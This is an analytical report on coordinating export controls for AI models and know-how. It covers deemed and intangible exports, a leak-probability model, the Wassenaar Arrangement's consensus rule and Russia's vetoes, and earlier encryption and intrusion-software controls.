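# Coordinating export controls on AI technology: the Wassenaar Arrangement, agreements among allies and extraterritorial rules

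## Export controls on knowledge and how they leak through other countries

An export control is a law that requires government permission to send specified items abroad. States have long used such laws to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from their rivals. They also apply them to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as lasers, machine tools, encryption software and computer chips. Export controls first affected artificial intelligence (AI) through chips, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised ones. In 2026 the United States and China also put controls on AI models themselves.

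A unilateral control, which only one state adopts, works badly when other states can supply the same thing, because the buyer goes elsewhere and the exporter loses the sale. Governments have therefore tried to act together. A plurilateral control is one that a chosen group of states adopts, usually allies that together dominate the supply of a product. A multilateral control comes from a standing regime with broad membership. The main such regime for dual-use items is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 member states and, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies*, decides by consensus. A state that cannot persuade the others may instead apply its own law abroad. The United States does this with its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over items that foreigners make with specified American technology.

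Most of these controls were developed for goods that pass through ports. Export law covers knowledge of how to build an AI model only through a handful of definitions.

### What counts as an export

An exporter must determine whether the law covers the item, whether the item is on the control list (the list of goods, software and technology whose export needs a licence), where it is going, who will use it and for what. In the United States, the rules for dual-use items are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the text current in April 2026, an item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, if it is of American origin, wherever it is, or if it is foreign-made but contains enough controlled American content or derives from certain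 American technology or software. BIS could require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, but it does not for most everyday products.

European law has a similar two-part structure. Under the 2021 dual-use regulation, as published by the Council of the EU, an exporter needs authorisation for anything on the common control list in Annex I. Under a second rule, which lawyers call a catch-all, an exporter may also need authorisation for an unlisted item if the authorities give notice that it may be used for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the EU's own summary of the regulation, describes authorisations ranging from individual licences, which cover one end-user for up to two years, to general authorisations, which let anyone who meets the conditions export to close partners such as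 Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Control lists distinguish goods, software and technology. In export law, "technology" means only the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The American definition, reproduced on the *Technology Definitions* page of the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), covers blueprints, formulae and manuals, as well as conversation and what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. A British licence to export a machine also covers the minimum technology needed to install, operate and repair it, according to the UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, but the know-how for building a second one needs a separate licence.

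Under the General Technology Note, a control normally covers only the know-how that is peculiar to the controlled item. The UK government illustrates this with an electronic converter that works from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius. If a firm makes it by the same process as a converter with an ordinary temperature range, which is not on the list, the process is not controlled. Only a technique unique to the extended range needs a licence. By the same test, much AI know-how is not controlled, because a lab trains its largest model with many of the same methods that a university group uses on a small one. To control such a method, a government would have to list the method itself or describe the controlled models so broadly that the small ones were covered too.

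An intangible transfer is an export of software or technology with no physical shipment. European law covers transmission by email, fax or telephone, and also making a file available electronically to someone outside the Union. Singapore Customs' *Intangible Transfer of Technology (ITT)* has nearly the same definition, which includes placing controlled technology on a server in Singapore so that someone outside can open it. The British guidance covers the most everyday situations. Reading a controlled document aloud on a call to someone overseas is a transfer, and so is sharing it on a screen or describing it closely enough to have the same effect. An employee who opens the firm's controlled files while abroad has exported them to that country, even without intending to show them to anyone. Whether a transfer is an export depends on where the people at each end are, regardless of where the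 server is.

American law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. A conversation in San Francisco can therefore count as an export to China. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. British controls depend on location instead of nationality. Except in cases involving weapons of mass destruction, a person in London may give controlled technology to anyone else in the United Kingdom without a licence.

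A re-export occurs when an item is sent from one foreign country to another. The United States claims authority over re-exports of anything subject to the EAR, so an American design lawfully exported to London still needs American permission to go on to Shanghai if the rules require it for that destination. There are also deemed re-exports, the counterpart of deemed exports. A London firm makes one to India when it shows American-origin technology to an Indian employee.

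### How know-how differs from a machine

An AI lab's knowledge takes several forms. Training methods are the procedures by which a model learns from data or from trial and error. Architectures are the designs of the network that does the learning. Data recipes specify which text, code and images to use, in what proportions and order, and how to clean them. Engineering experience includes knowing why a training run on ten thousand chips fails in its third week and what to do about it. The model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They make the model work, and anyone who has the file can copy them.

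Model weights, training methods and engineering experience differ in how easily they leak. The weights of a leading model consist of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, so a thief has to get a very large file out of a guarded network. A training method may fit on one page, or take one sentence to explain to someone who knows the field. Engineering experience is the hardest to write down, so it tends to move only when the person who has it moves.

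Knowledge is harder to control than chips. A smuggler who wants ten thousand chips must move ten thousand, but one copy of a technical method is enough, and its owner still has the original and may never find out that it was copied. Knowledge also passes no customs post where an officer could inspect it. Governments keep some control over a machine after export because it needs parts and service. BIS has similar control over software that runs on renewable licence keys, because if a new export control covers the customer, the next key also needs an export licence. A researcher who has understood a method needs nothing more from the exporter, so a government can't recall the knowledge or cut off its use.

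Independent discovery is different from a leak. If a second team works out the same method from published results and its own experiments, there is no export to license. Controls may even encourage independent discovery. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of the idea that countries must loosen AI rules to win a race, cites Chinese developers who lacked the best chips and pioneered more efficient methods on a weaker, export-restricted chip. The paper adds that companies under controls filed more patents and spent more on research. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, since firms in a favoured, fast-growing industry might have done both anyway.

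### The routes out

Controlled knowledge can leak most simply through a lab in an allied country that already has it, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, or Mistral AI in Paris. Outside the alliances, China has several companies near the frontier, and other countries build on their work. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Singapore's national model is now based on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and so is K2-Think in the United Arab Emirates. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the United States alone stopped advancing, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, they expect the next closest actor to catch up within a couple of years.

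A second route is through a company's foreign subsidiary or office, which the law covers fairly thoroughly on paper. Sending controlled technology from a firm's San Francisco office to its London office is an export like any other. British rules treat transfers from London to San Francisco the same way, and a multinational whose offices share one computer system needs a licence before colleagues overseas can open controlled files. The rules are hard to apply because a research group spread over two continents exchanges code, charts and half-formed ideas all day, and somebody has to decide which of them the control list covers.

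Researchers also change employers and countries. According to a count by the think tank MacroPolo, cited in Lawfare, more than two-thirds of the top-tier AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading labs is as high as 70 percent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. These figures do not show how many researchers will leave. The deemed export rule also covers fewer people than the figures suggest, because many foreign-born staff are now American citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not treat as foreign persons. Still, a strict rule on foreign nationals shuts a lab's own engineers out of their work, and those engineers can then take what they already know to a competitor elsewhere. Non-disclosure agreements and trade secret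 law can stop a departing employee from handing over a particular document, but they do little to protect methods and general insight, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues spread with every change of job.

A licensed recipient can pass the knowledge on. US re-export rules restrict this but allow some sharing within foreign companies, in effect leaving the employer to police it. Under conditions set by BIS, a foreign company that may lawfully hold the technology can share it with regular employees from a group of close partner countries without seeking further permission. It can also share it with employees of other nationalities if, for instance, it screens them for ties to arms-embargoed countries (including China), has them sign non-disclosure agreements and keeps the records.

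Publication is the last route, and most controls deliberately leave it open. Both American and British law exempt information that is freely available to the public, as well as basic or fundamental research, and the UK government states in *Export controls applying to academic research* that it does not wish to vet scientific papers. The two countries treat unpublished manuscripts differently. An American author may send one to foreign reviewers as though it were already public, while a British author needs a licence to do so if the draft contains controlled technology.

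Remote use of a model is hard to classify as one of these routes, because the user receives answers but never the weights or the code. The Commerce Department had consistently held that such access to cloud software is not an export, but it abandoned that position in its June 2026 order to the AI company Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

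### One method in four places

Suppose, under existing rules, that an American lab finds a way to train models with half the usual computing power. The US government adds the method to its control list and requires a licence to send it to China. No other government lists it. Three teams abroad also know the method. A London team that belongs to the lab received it from head office, an independent company in Paris worked it out alone, and a team in Singapore learned it from one of the lab's former researchers.

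In London, the method is of American origin and stays subject to the EAR. If an engineer there emails it to a partner in Beijing, that is a re-export and needs a licence from BIS. If the engineer explains it to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, that is a deemed re-export to China, which is lawful only if the firm meets the screening conditions or has a licence. The method is not on the British list, so the email needs no British licence unless there is concern about its end use, for example in weapons of mass destruction. The conversation would not need a British licence even if the method were listed. British officials therefore have no breach of their own law to investigate. BIS may make inquiries abroad, but it undertakes to respect the host country's laws as far as possible, and its main leverage is over the parent company in America.

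American controls barely reach the method in Paris, because it is not in the United States, did not originate there and contains nothing American. They could apply if the United States wrote a foreign direct product rule to cover it. They could also apply through commingling. If the Paris team drew partly on controlled American documents, its technology becomes subject to the EAR on the way to China once the American share exceeds 25 percent of the total value. For embargoed states such as Iran the threshold is 10 percent. The firm calculates the share itself, from market prices or production costs, and must file a one-time report before relying on the result. It is hard to see how anyone would price the American part of a training method. Under European law, the method is not in Annex I, so the company may sell it to a buyer in Shanghai unless the catch-all applies or France imposes its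 own licence requirement, as member states may do for unlisted items for reasons of public security.

The Paris team might also post the method on the internet, which requires no European authorisation. Anyone in China could then read it. The information would also count as published under American rules, so the American lab would be free to export whatever the post contains.

The law is least clear in Singapore. What the researcher remembers is still legally American technology, so passing it on to Shenzhen would require a licence from BIS. Singapore's own permit doesn't cover this method, because it applies to controlled strategic technology and anything that may serve weapons of mass destruction. The American lab could sue over the non-disclosure agreement, but someone would have to prove that the Singapore team remembered the method rather than rediscovered it, which gets harder every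 month. The team will also alter what it was told. Under the American definition that DTSA reproduces, modifying a design creates a new item, and know-how for the modified design is technology for that new item. How much of that technology is still American again depends on commingled value.

If Britain, the EU and Singapore listed the method too, their controls would cover electronic transfers, but people would still be mostly free to go abroad and explain it in person. The emails from London, Paris and Singapore would need licences at home, while the talk at the desk in London still would not. A British researcher could also move to Shenzhen and explain the method from there without a British licence, except in cases involving weapons of mass destruction. In the EU, a spoken description is an export when it travels over a telephone line or something similar. Face-to-face teaching falls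 under separate provisions on technical assistance, which the regulation ties to weapons of mass destruction and a few military uses.

### How one holder undoes the rest

A simple calculation shows what all this does to a secret. The figures are an illustration and do not estimate any real lab's security. Suppose n holders know the method, and each has the same probability p of leaking it to the target country within a year, independently of the others. One holder keeps quiet with probability 1 − p. The secret survives the year only if every holder does, so the probabilities multiply:

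survival = (1 − p)^n

If p is 5 percent, a secret with one holder has a 95 percent chance of lasting the year. With four holders, the chance falls to 81 percent, and with twenty, to 36 percent. Small risks also add up when counting individual people instead of organisations. If two hundred researchers each have a 1 percent chance of leaking the secret, it has a 13 percent chance of lasting the year.

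Some holders are more careful than others, so each has its own p, and the survival probability is the product of the separate terms. Because no term can be greater than one, the product cannot exceed the smallest of them. Suppose a holder under an effective control leaks with probability 5 percent in a year, and a holder under no control with probability 60 percent. The results for the four places in the example are then as follows.

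| Who controls the method | Chance that it stays secret for a year |
|---|---|
| The United States only | 6% |
| The United States only, and perfectly | 6.4% |
| Everyone except Paris | 34% |
| Everyone except Paris, with the other three cutting their own risk to 1% | 39% |
| Everyone except Paris, which takes half-measures that cut its risk to 30% | 60% |
| All four | 81% |

Perfect secrecy in America adds less than half a percentage point to the chance that the knowledge stays secret if the other three holders change nothing. If Paris is the only gap, much stricter controls by the other three raise that chance from 34 to 39 percent, and could never raise it past 40, whereas even a weak control in Paris raises it to 60. For a government with a fixed amount of effort, this favors diplomacy over stricter rules at home. Independent discovery counts as one more holder, the target country's own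 researchers, and no export control can lower the probability that they find the knowledge themselves.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that leaks are independent. In practice they often happen together, because a break-in at a supplier that several labs share, or a start-up that recruits from all of them, can expose everybody at once. If each holder's risk stays the same, leaks that tend to happen together make the secret more likely to survive than the formula suggests. In the extreme case, where four holders each have a 5 percent risk and either all leak or none do, the secret has a 95 percent chance of surviving instead of 81 percent.

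The formula also leaves out partial knowledge. A rival may learn only that a method exists and roughly what it achieves, which can be enough to send its researchers in the right direction. Or it may obtain the full written description but lack the engineering experience or chips to make the method work.

Keeping a method secret may be worthwhile even if it eventually leaks. If the leak rates behind the table stay constant, the average wait for the first leak is a little over four months when only the United States controls the method, about eleven months when all four places except Paris do, and nearly five years when all four do. Scher and colleagues attribute a delay of the same kind, six months, to an American pause, though they were writing about a halt in development, not a secret. Six months could be enough time to repair software that a new model has learned to attack, but it does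 little for a government that wants a rival never to have the method.

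## The Wassenaar Arrangement and Russia's veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so any of its 42 members, including Russia, can block a proposal. Officials and analysts say Russia has used this rule since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to keep new technologies off the control list and new members out.

### From COCOM to Wassenaar

The Arrangement replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Western states founded COCOM in 1949, largely to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union and its allies, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), an article from the South China Morning Post. Members kept common lists, and a member that wanted to sell a sensitive listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others, any of which could block the sale. The United States could stop a French or Japanese export this way without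 applying its own law abroad. The allies tolerated this because they faced a common enemy.

In November 1993 COCOM's 17 members agreed to end it, according to the history in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. The members kept applying its lists through national law until the Arrangement's own lists took effect on 1 November 1996.

Russia joined the talks in September 1995 along with four central European states, so a country that COCOM had existed to contain had a say in the new rules before they were adopted. The inaugural meeting in April 1996 broke off because the participants could not reach consensus, and the 33 founding states did not approve the basic text, the Initial Elements, until July.

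Wassenaar's founders kept the common list but gave up the right COCOM members had to veto one another's exports. Under the Initial Elements, each state has sole responsibility for allowing or refusing an export, and the Arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. Any member can, however, veto an addition to the list.

### What the members owe one another

The members hold a plenary meeting at least once a year, normally in Vienna in December, and the chair rotates annually. An Experts Group prepares changes to the lists, and a General Working Group deals with policy. Licensing and enforcement officers also meet once a year, and a small secretariat supports this work, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

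The Arrangement is not a treaty. Its members undertake to control everything on two lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use items, but they do so through national law and at their own discretion. The Initial Elements set no penalty for failing to do so. In a footnote to the Initial Elements, as they stood in 2014, Russia and Ukraine described the dual-use list as a reference list that helps in selecting items. France took the same position until 2009. Russia can therefore veto wording that most other members write into law, while treating the list as guidance.

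Members' firmest obligations are to share information. They report the licences they refuse for exports of dual-use items to non-members. For most of the list, they do this in bulk twice a year, but they report each refusal for items on a shorter Sensitive List separately, within 60 days. If another member approves essentially the same sale within three years of the refusal, it must tell all the others within 60 days, but it does not have to ask them first.

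These notices cover only exports to countries outside the Arrangement. Because Russia is a member, other members have no duty to report a refusal to sell it a laser, and Russia is entitled to receive these notices.

National discretion also means that listing an item does little to determine whether a particular sale goes ahead. In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest features on chips, from the Dutch company ASML. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, which meant only that ASML needed a Dutch licence to export it. American officials had no vote on that licence. According to a Reuters report cited by The Star, they lobbied the Dutch government to refuse it.

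### From technical paper to national law

A change to the dual-use list begins with a technical paper in which one government describes an item, proposes wording for an entry and explains the military risk. Specialists from the member governments then review the paper in the Experts Group. Their criteria include whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the Arrangement and whether governments can control it effectively. Many entries set a technical threshold, such as a level of laser power, and the specialists also argue about where to set it because it determines how much civilian trade will need a licence.

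The plenary adopts the text in December if every member accepts it. If any member refuses, the sponsor can rewrite the proposal and try again the following year. Members can also decide between meetings by a silence procedure, under which a text passes unless a member objects before a deadline, so each member can still block it. They made one small amendment that way in 2004. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the time needed to add a new technology at up to three years.

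The rules for exporters change only when their own government amends its law. The European Union updates its common list about once a year. The November 2025 update is based on the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The later dates below come from the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) and *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

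| Step | Date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Technical paper and talks among experts | Before December 2024 | Up to three years |
| The Arrangement issues its new list | 5 December 2024 | At the close of the plenary |
| The Commission signs the matching EU regulation | 8 September 2025 | Nine months |
| The EU publishes the regulation | 14 November 2025 | Just over two months |
| The regulation takes effect | 15 November 2025 | One day |

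The two months before publication give the European Parliament and the member states time to object. The next round moved at about the same pace. The plenary met in December 2025, and the Commission announced the matching EU list on 14 September 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported. Some governments copy the Wassenaar list almost directly. Global Affairs Canada, for example, reproduces its general notes in the guide to Canadian controls and keeps the entry numbers, adding its own prefix.

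A proposal can therefore take nearly four years to become European law. If rivals can catch up in roughly the six months that Scher and colleagues guessed, a training method would be common knowledge in the industry long before an exporter in Paris needed a licence for it.

### Know-how on the list, and the missing entry for AI

The Wassenaar Arrangement's texts cover knowledge thoroughly. *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) reprints the Arrangement's definition of technology, which includes training, consulting and "working knowledge" as well as documents. The members agreed there that national laws should define intangible exports, both oral and electronic, and specify when such an export takes place. They also agreed that exporters should keep records of what they transferred and to whom, and that governments should check on exporters, train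 investigators, penalise violations and, where the law allows, monitor organisations they suspect of unlicensed transfers.

These are recommendations, and the members have not all gone as far: British law, for one, still leaves most face-to-face explanation uncontrolled.

The General Technology Note confines controls on know-how to what is peculiar to a listed item, but that know-how stays controlled even when someone applies it to an unlisted item. If the members listed only the largest AI models, exporting a training method peculiar to those models would require a licence even if the buyer meant to use it on a small one.

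The members would first have to list a model, though, and the computer chapter of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) has no entry for AI models, their weights or training methods. The closest-sounding entry is for "neural computers", machines whose hardware can change the strength and number of the connections between its components based on earlier data. An ordinary AI chip instead keeps a model's weights in memory as numbers and does arithmetic with them.

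The same chapter controls powerful computers by a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which adds up the speeds of a computer's processors:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the number of additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long that a processor can perform each second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which work on many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The 2022 list controls computers that exceed 70 trillion weighted operations a second. A machine made of vector processors reaches that level at about 78 trillion actual operations a second.

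The adjusted peak performance (APP) threshold was a sensible measure of a supercomputer for scientific work, but it is a poor guide to the capacity to train an AI model. Engineers who simulate weather or explosions need 64-bit precision, while AI developers train their models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip that handles only these shorter numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it is. The calculation also ignores connections over a local network, so ten thousand machines in one data centre do not count as one computer, though a separate entry covers some of the fast links between computers.

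An entry for AI models would also be hard to draft. Members would have to decide whether to treat model weights as software, as technology or as a new category, because weights are neither instructions for a computer, like ordinary software, nor a description of how to build something. If they chose software, the list's general exemption for programs in the public domain would probably cover models whose weights anyone can download. Members have listed software and related know-how before, for encryption and for intrusion software, which defeats a computer's defences.

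### What Russia has blocked

Under the Initial Elements, members treat the information they exchange as privileged diplomatic communications. They publish the lists they agree on, but not failed proposals or who objected to them. Any account of Russia's conduct therefore relies on a few public facts and on what officials and analysts report.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has admitted no new members since India joined at the end of 2017. Its plenary did not meet between 2019 and late 2022 because of the pandemic, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). Members have updated the control lists at every plenary since. A growing number of governments have adopted their own controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other advanced technology without waiting for the Arrangement to agree on them, and in November 2025 the EU added controls on items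 that none of the multilateral regimes had agreed on.

In *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which covers 2025, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) attribute the failure to agree on several additions to a Russian veto. They report that states and the EU then adopted controls on items that members had proposed and discussed within the Arrangement. The items Russia blocked have to be inferred, but the quantum and chip entries on national lists are the obvious candidates. The Commission's description of its September 2026 list supports this inference. It says the list includes "additional commitments" that EU governments accepted within the Arrangement, which fits texts that many members supported but the plenary could not adopt.

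Russia has an evident motive to block new entries. EU sanctions ban the export to Russia of everything on the EU's dual-use list, so each entry Russia accepts in Vienna is likely to become another item that European firms cannot sell to it. CSIS describes Russia's aims more broadly, saying that it wants to keep its international standing, prevent the Arrangement from being used against it, and veto proposals that could harm its economy or security.

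Russia's motive for blocking proposals does not prove that it was the only obstacle. When one member refuses a text, the others no longer have to take a position on it, so a government that disliked the proposal for commercial reasons can keep quiet. Outsiders cannot tell whether a failed proposal had 41 supporters or 30.

The evidence on membership is more direct, because applicants are free to talk. Montenegro, a NATO member and EU candidate, began trying to join about ten years ago. A Montenegrin government document states that Russia "has been obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time", although Montenegro meets all the conditions. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a republished Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty report, quotes the document and adds that the Russian embassy did not answer questions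 about it. This is the official account of only one party, which is on poor terms with Moscow.

Albania's case is similar, except that nobody has publicly named the state responsible. The European Commission reported only that one participating country had kept Albania from completing the accession process. Serbia, which has much friendlier relations with Moscow, is also waiting, according to the military analyst Aleksandar Radić. If Russia is behind that delay too, it is holding up enlargement generally, not just punishing NATO members. But another government might just as well be blocking Serbia.

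These delays weaken technology controls less than vetoes of changes to the control lists do. Montenegro already follows the Arrangement's rules, Radić says, and any country can copy the lists without joining.

### The work that continues

The Arrangement still updates its control lists, though every change needs Russia's consent. At the plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025, members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems, which they now consider to have no military significance.

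Most of these changes are routine maintenance of the list. They keep it credible and matter to firms that make lasers for cars, but the chair's summary does not mention quantum computing, advanced chips or AI. This fits SIPRI's account of a regime that can still make incremental updates while contested additions fail. The members also reviewed the pending membership applications in 2025 and admitted nobody.

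The lists are useful far beyond the membership. CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), head of the Arrangement's secretariat, called the lists a global standard and a public good, and said the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries. A government that wants to control chip equipment can copy a tested definition instead of writing one, and a company that trades in ten countries can classify a product once. But the lists become less useful each year that the most important new technologies stay off them.

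South Korea was due to chair the next plenary in Vienna in December 2026, which was also to mark the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. No outcome appears to have been made public by 5 December.

### Expelling Russia, starting again or working around it

American and European officials began seriously discussing a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024, at a meeting of the US–EU Trade and Technology Council. The phrase covers several quite different plans.

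The Initial Elements contain rules for admitting members but none for expelling them. Because all decisions require consensus, Russia would have to agree to its own removal, and the other 41 members could not switch to majority voting without its consent. CSIS finds few precedents in other bodies, one of them the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016. It also warns that trying to expel Russia could alienate other members and end as a "minus several", with the Arrangement losing several members instead of one. The main concerns are India and Turkey, which have kept up extensive trade with Russia and add a good deal to the Arrangement's reach.

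The members could instead leave and found a new regime. The usual objection is legal, because many countries tie their controls to the Wassenaar lists. The EU's Annex I names the Arrangement as one of its sources, and CSIS argues that dissolving the regime could undermine the national laws tied to it. The end of COCOM suggests that this problem is manageable. Governments agreed then to keep the old lists in force until they had new ones, and they kept controlling exports in the meantime without a regime.

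Membership is the harder problem. According to CSIS, European governments worry that a new coalition would openly target China and that Beijing would retaliate against their trade and investment. A regime that did not mention China might attract more of them but would give the United States less of what it wants. If India and Turkey stayed out, they might voluntarily keep following the old lists, as Singapore does, but they would not be committed to following the new ones.

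Governments have left the Arrangement as it is and adopted matching controls outside it. This avoids a diplomatic rupture, and CSIS reports that experts see it as the future of export control. European industry groups want more coordination than this provides. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained that the difficulty of adding items to the Wassenaar lists had led to uncoordinated national decisions. VDMA, which represents German and European machine builders, wanted members to apply the texts they had discussed at Wassenaar regardless of what Russia did, while two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to set up its own regime.

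Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed out that if France controls an item and a neighbouring member state does not, a firm can move the item freely within the single market to the neighbour and export it from there. In 2024 the Commission proposed letting member states jointly adopt the controls that Russia had vetoed, and its later lists partly achieve this.

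Parallel controls fall outside the Wassenaar rule on undercutting, which covers only items on the Arrangement's own Sensitive List. When a government refuses a licence under a national list, Wassenaar doesn't require it to tell anyone, or require a partner that then approves the same sale to report it. States that match their lists but don't tell each other about refusals can therefore undercut one another without knowing it.

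### China and the other members' interests

Even a regime without Russia would leave out China, the world's largest exporter of goods and home to several AI companies near the frontier. In February 2026, the South China Morning Post reported, citing a diplomatic source in Vienna, that China had never applied to join the Arrangement. If it did, the source said, members such as Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan could have different views. Any one of them could block China, as some member has blocked Albania.

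China's attitude is mixed. It held five rounds of talks with the Arrangement, the last in 2008, and still attends regular briefings. In 2004 it applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar body for missiles, but the members did not admit it. A 2015 Saferworld report found a sense among Chinese policy elites that China was unlikely to apply to Wassenaar until the missile regime admitted it. In 2022 the Chinese foreign ministry complained that certain countries were trying to turn the existing regimes into a new COCOM. China nevertheless takes some of its own control entries, including those for drones, from the Wassenaar list.

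There is a real case for admitting China. Members consider whether buyers can get an item from outside the Arrangement, and they may relax or delete entries for widely available items. The more advanced technology Chinese firms sell, the weaker the grounds for controlling it elsewhere. This could be decisive for AI. A government that proposed to list a class of models would have to explain what the control would achieve when Chinese companies offer similar ones. If China joined and applied the list, at least part of that supply would come under control.

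Admitting China would have serious drawbacks for any government that sees China as the main risk. China would gain a veto over every later change to the list. Members would no longer have to report refusals to sell to China, because the reporting rules apply only to exports to non-members, and Chinese officials would be entitled to the notices about the remaining non-members. Russia already has these rights and this exemption as a member. A regime that included China might still help to keep weapons technology from terrorists or countries at war, but it could hardly coordinate a policy of keeping AI know-how from China.

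The members disagreed about China long before the dispute with Russia. At a US Senate hearing in April 2000, according to The Star, Senator Fred Thompson said that the United States and its allies disagreed about how to deal with China and so-called rogue states. William Reinsch, who then headed export administration at the Commerce Department and later co-wrote the CSIS analysis, testified that some members did not regard China as a target of the regime and wanted it to join. He said the members with the most advanced industrial economies saw China as an important market and intended to serve it.

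That testimony is a quarter of a century old, and several of those governments have since grown warier. According to CSIS, eleven American partners, nine of them in Europe, had adopted or announced controls on quantum, chip and similar technologies by late 2024. If Russia left, the remaining members could probably add some of those controls to the common list, provided that India, Turkey and the other members agreed. An entry for AI models or training methods would start with much less agreement, because it would cover a product that businesses everywhere want to buy and sell, and each of the 41 remaining governments would still have a veto.

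Russia's departure would also leave each member free to decide its own export licences. If all 41 remaining members agreed to add a training method to the control list, any of them could still license its export to China. The others would at most receive a notice some weeks later, after the method had been transferred.

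## Encryption and intrusion software: two earlier Wassenaar controls on software and know-how

Wassenaar's members have twice agreed to control something that spreads as text and code. In December 1998 they tightened the rules on strong mass-market encryption software. In December 2013 they added controls on tools for breaking into computers and on the know-how for developing software that does so. The members reached the required consensus both times, but problems arose when each government turned the agreed text into national law in its own way. The members later loosened both controls, the first after about two years and the second after four.

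### American encryption controls in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and a key of k bits has 2^k possible values. A programmer can use a longer key with hardly any extra work, but each added bit doubles the work of an eavesdropper who tries every key. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about 18 hours for 56 bits, more than six months for 64 bits and about ten quintillion years for 128 bits.

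The US government originally treated nearly all encryption as a munition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, last updated in 2001. The State Department generally let companies export products with 40-bit keys. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could get some software that used DES, the government's 56-bit standard for unclassified data. American law did not limit encryption within the country, but software companies said that writing a separate, weaker version for foreign customers was impractical.

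In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list and tried to use export permission to change how companies designed their products. Companies could export products with keys of any length if the products had "key recovery", meaning a third party kept a spare key that the authorities could obtain. They could export 56-bit products without key recovery only if they agreed to develop it within two years.

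The controls also covered know-how. Under the deemed export rule, a cryptographer who spoke at an American conference with foreigners in the audience could in theory need a licence. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing the source code of several encryption algorithms, but not a diskette with the same code. The government said it controlled software for what it could do, regardless of any ideas it also expressed. Anyone abroad who had the book could type in the code, and a federal court later ordered a hearing on whether having it on diskette made a real difference to someone who wanted a working system.

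### How far encryption had already spread

American companies argued that foreign buyers were going elsewhere. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, a survey from George Washington University, tried to count the foreign alternatives. They built on an earlier survey, which ran from April 1993 to December 1997, by posting a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists for cryptographers, going through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web, which produced most of the new entries. By May 1999 they had found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products in 29 countries seventeen months earlier. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the products used algorithms with longer keys than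 DES.

The survey also gives some idea of how the know-how had spread. At least 123 of the foreign products used Triple DES, which applies the American standard three times with two or three different keys. Others used Blowfish, by the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier, or IDEA, a Swiss design. Once an algorithm had been published, a company in Estonia or Mexico needed only competent programmers to build a product around it.

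The amount of trade American companies lost is harder to estimate. Hoffman and colleagues counted products, so a program that hardly anybody bought counted as much as a market leader. They judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average, but based this on products they had bought or downloaded over the years and reported no systematic test. Americans for Computer Privacy, one of the groups the Commerce Department consulted as representatives of industry, helped pay for the survey, and two of the five authors worked for an American security company. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which the survey summarises, had found that American software still dominated world markets. But it also reported that buyers could not check how strong a product was and sometimes chose a foreign one because the American one looked weaker.

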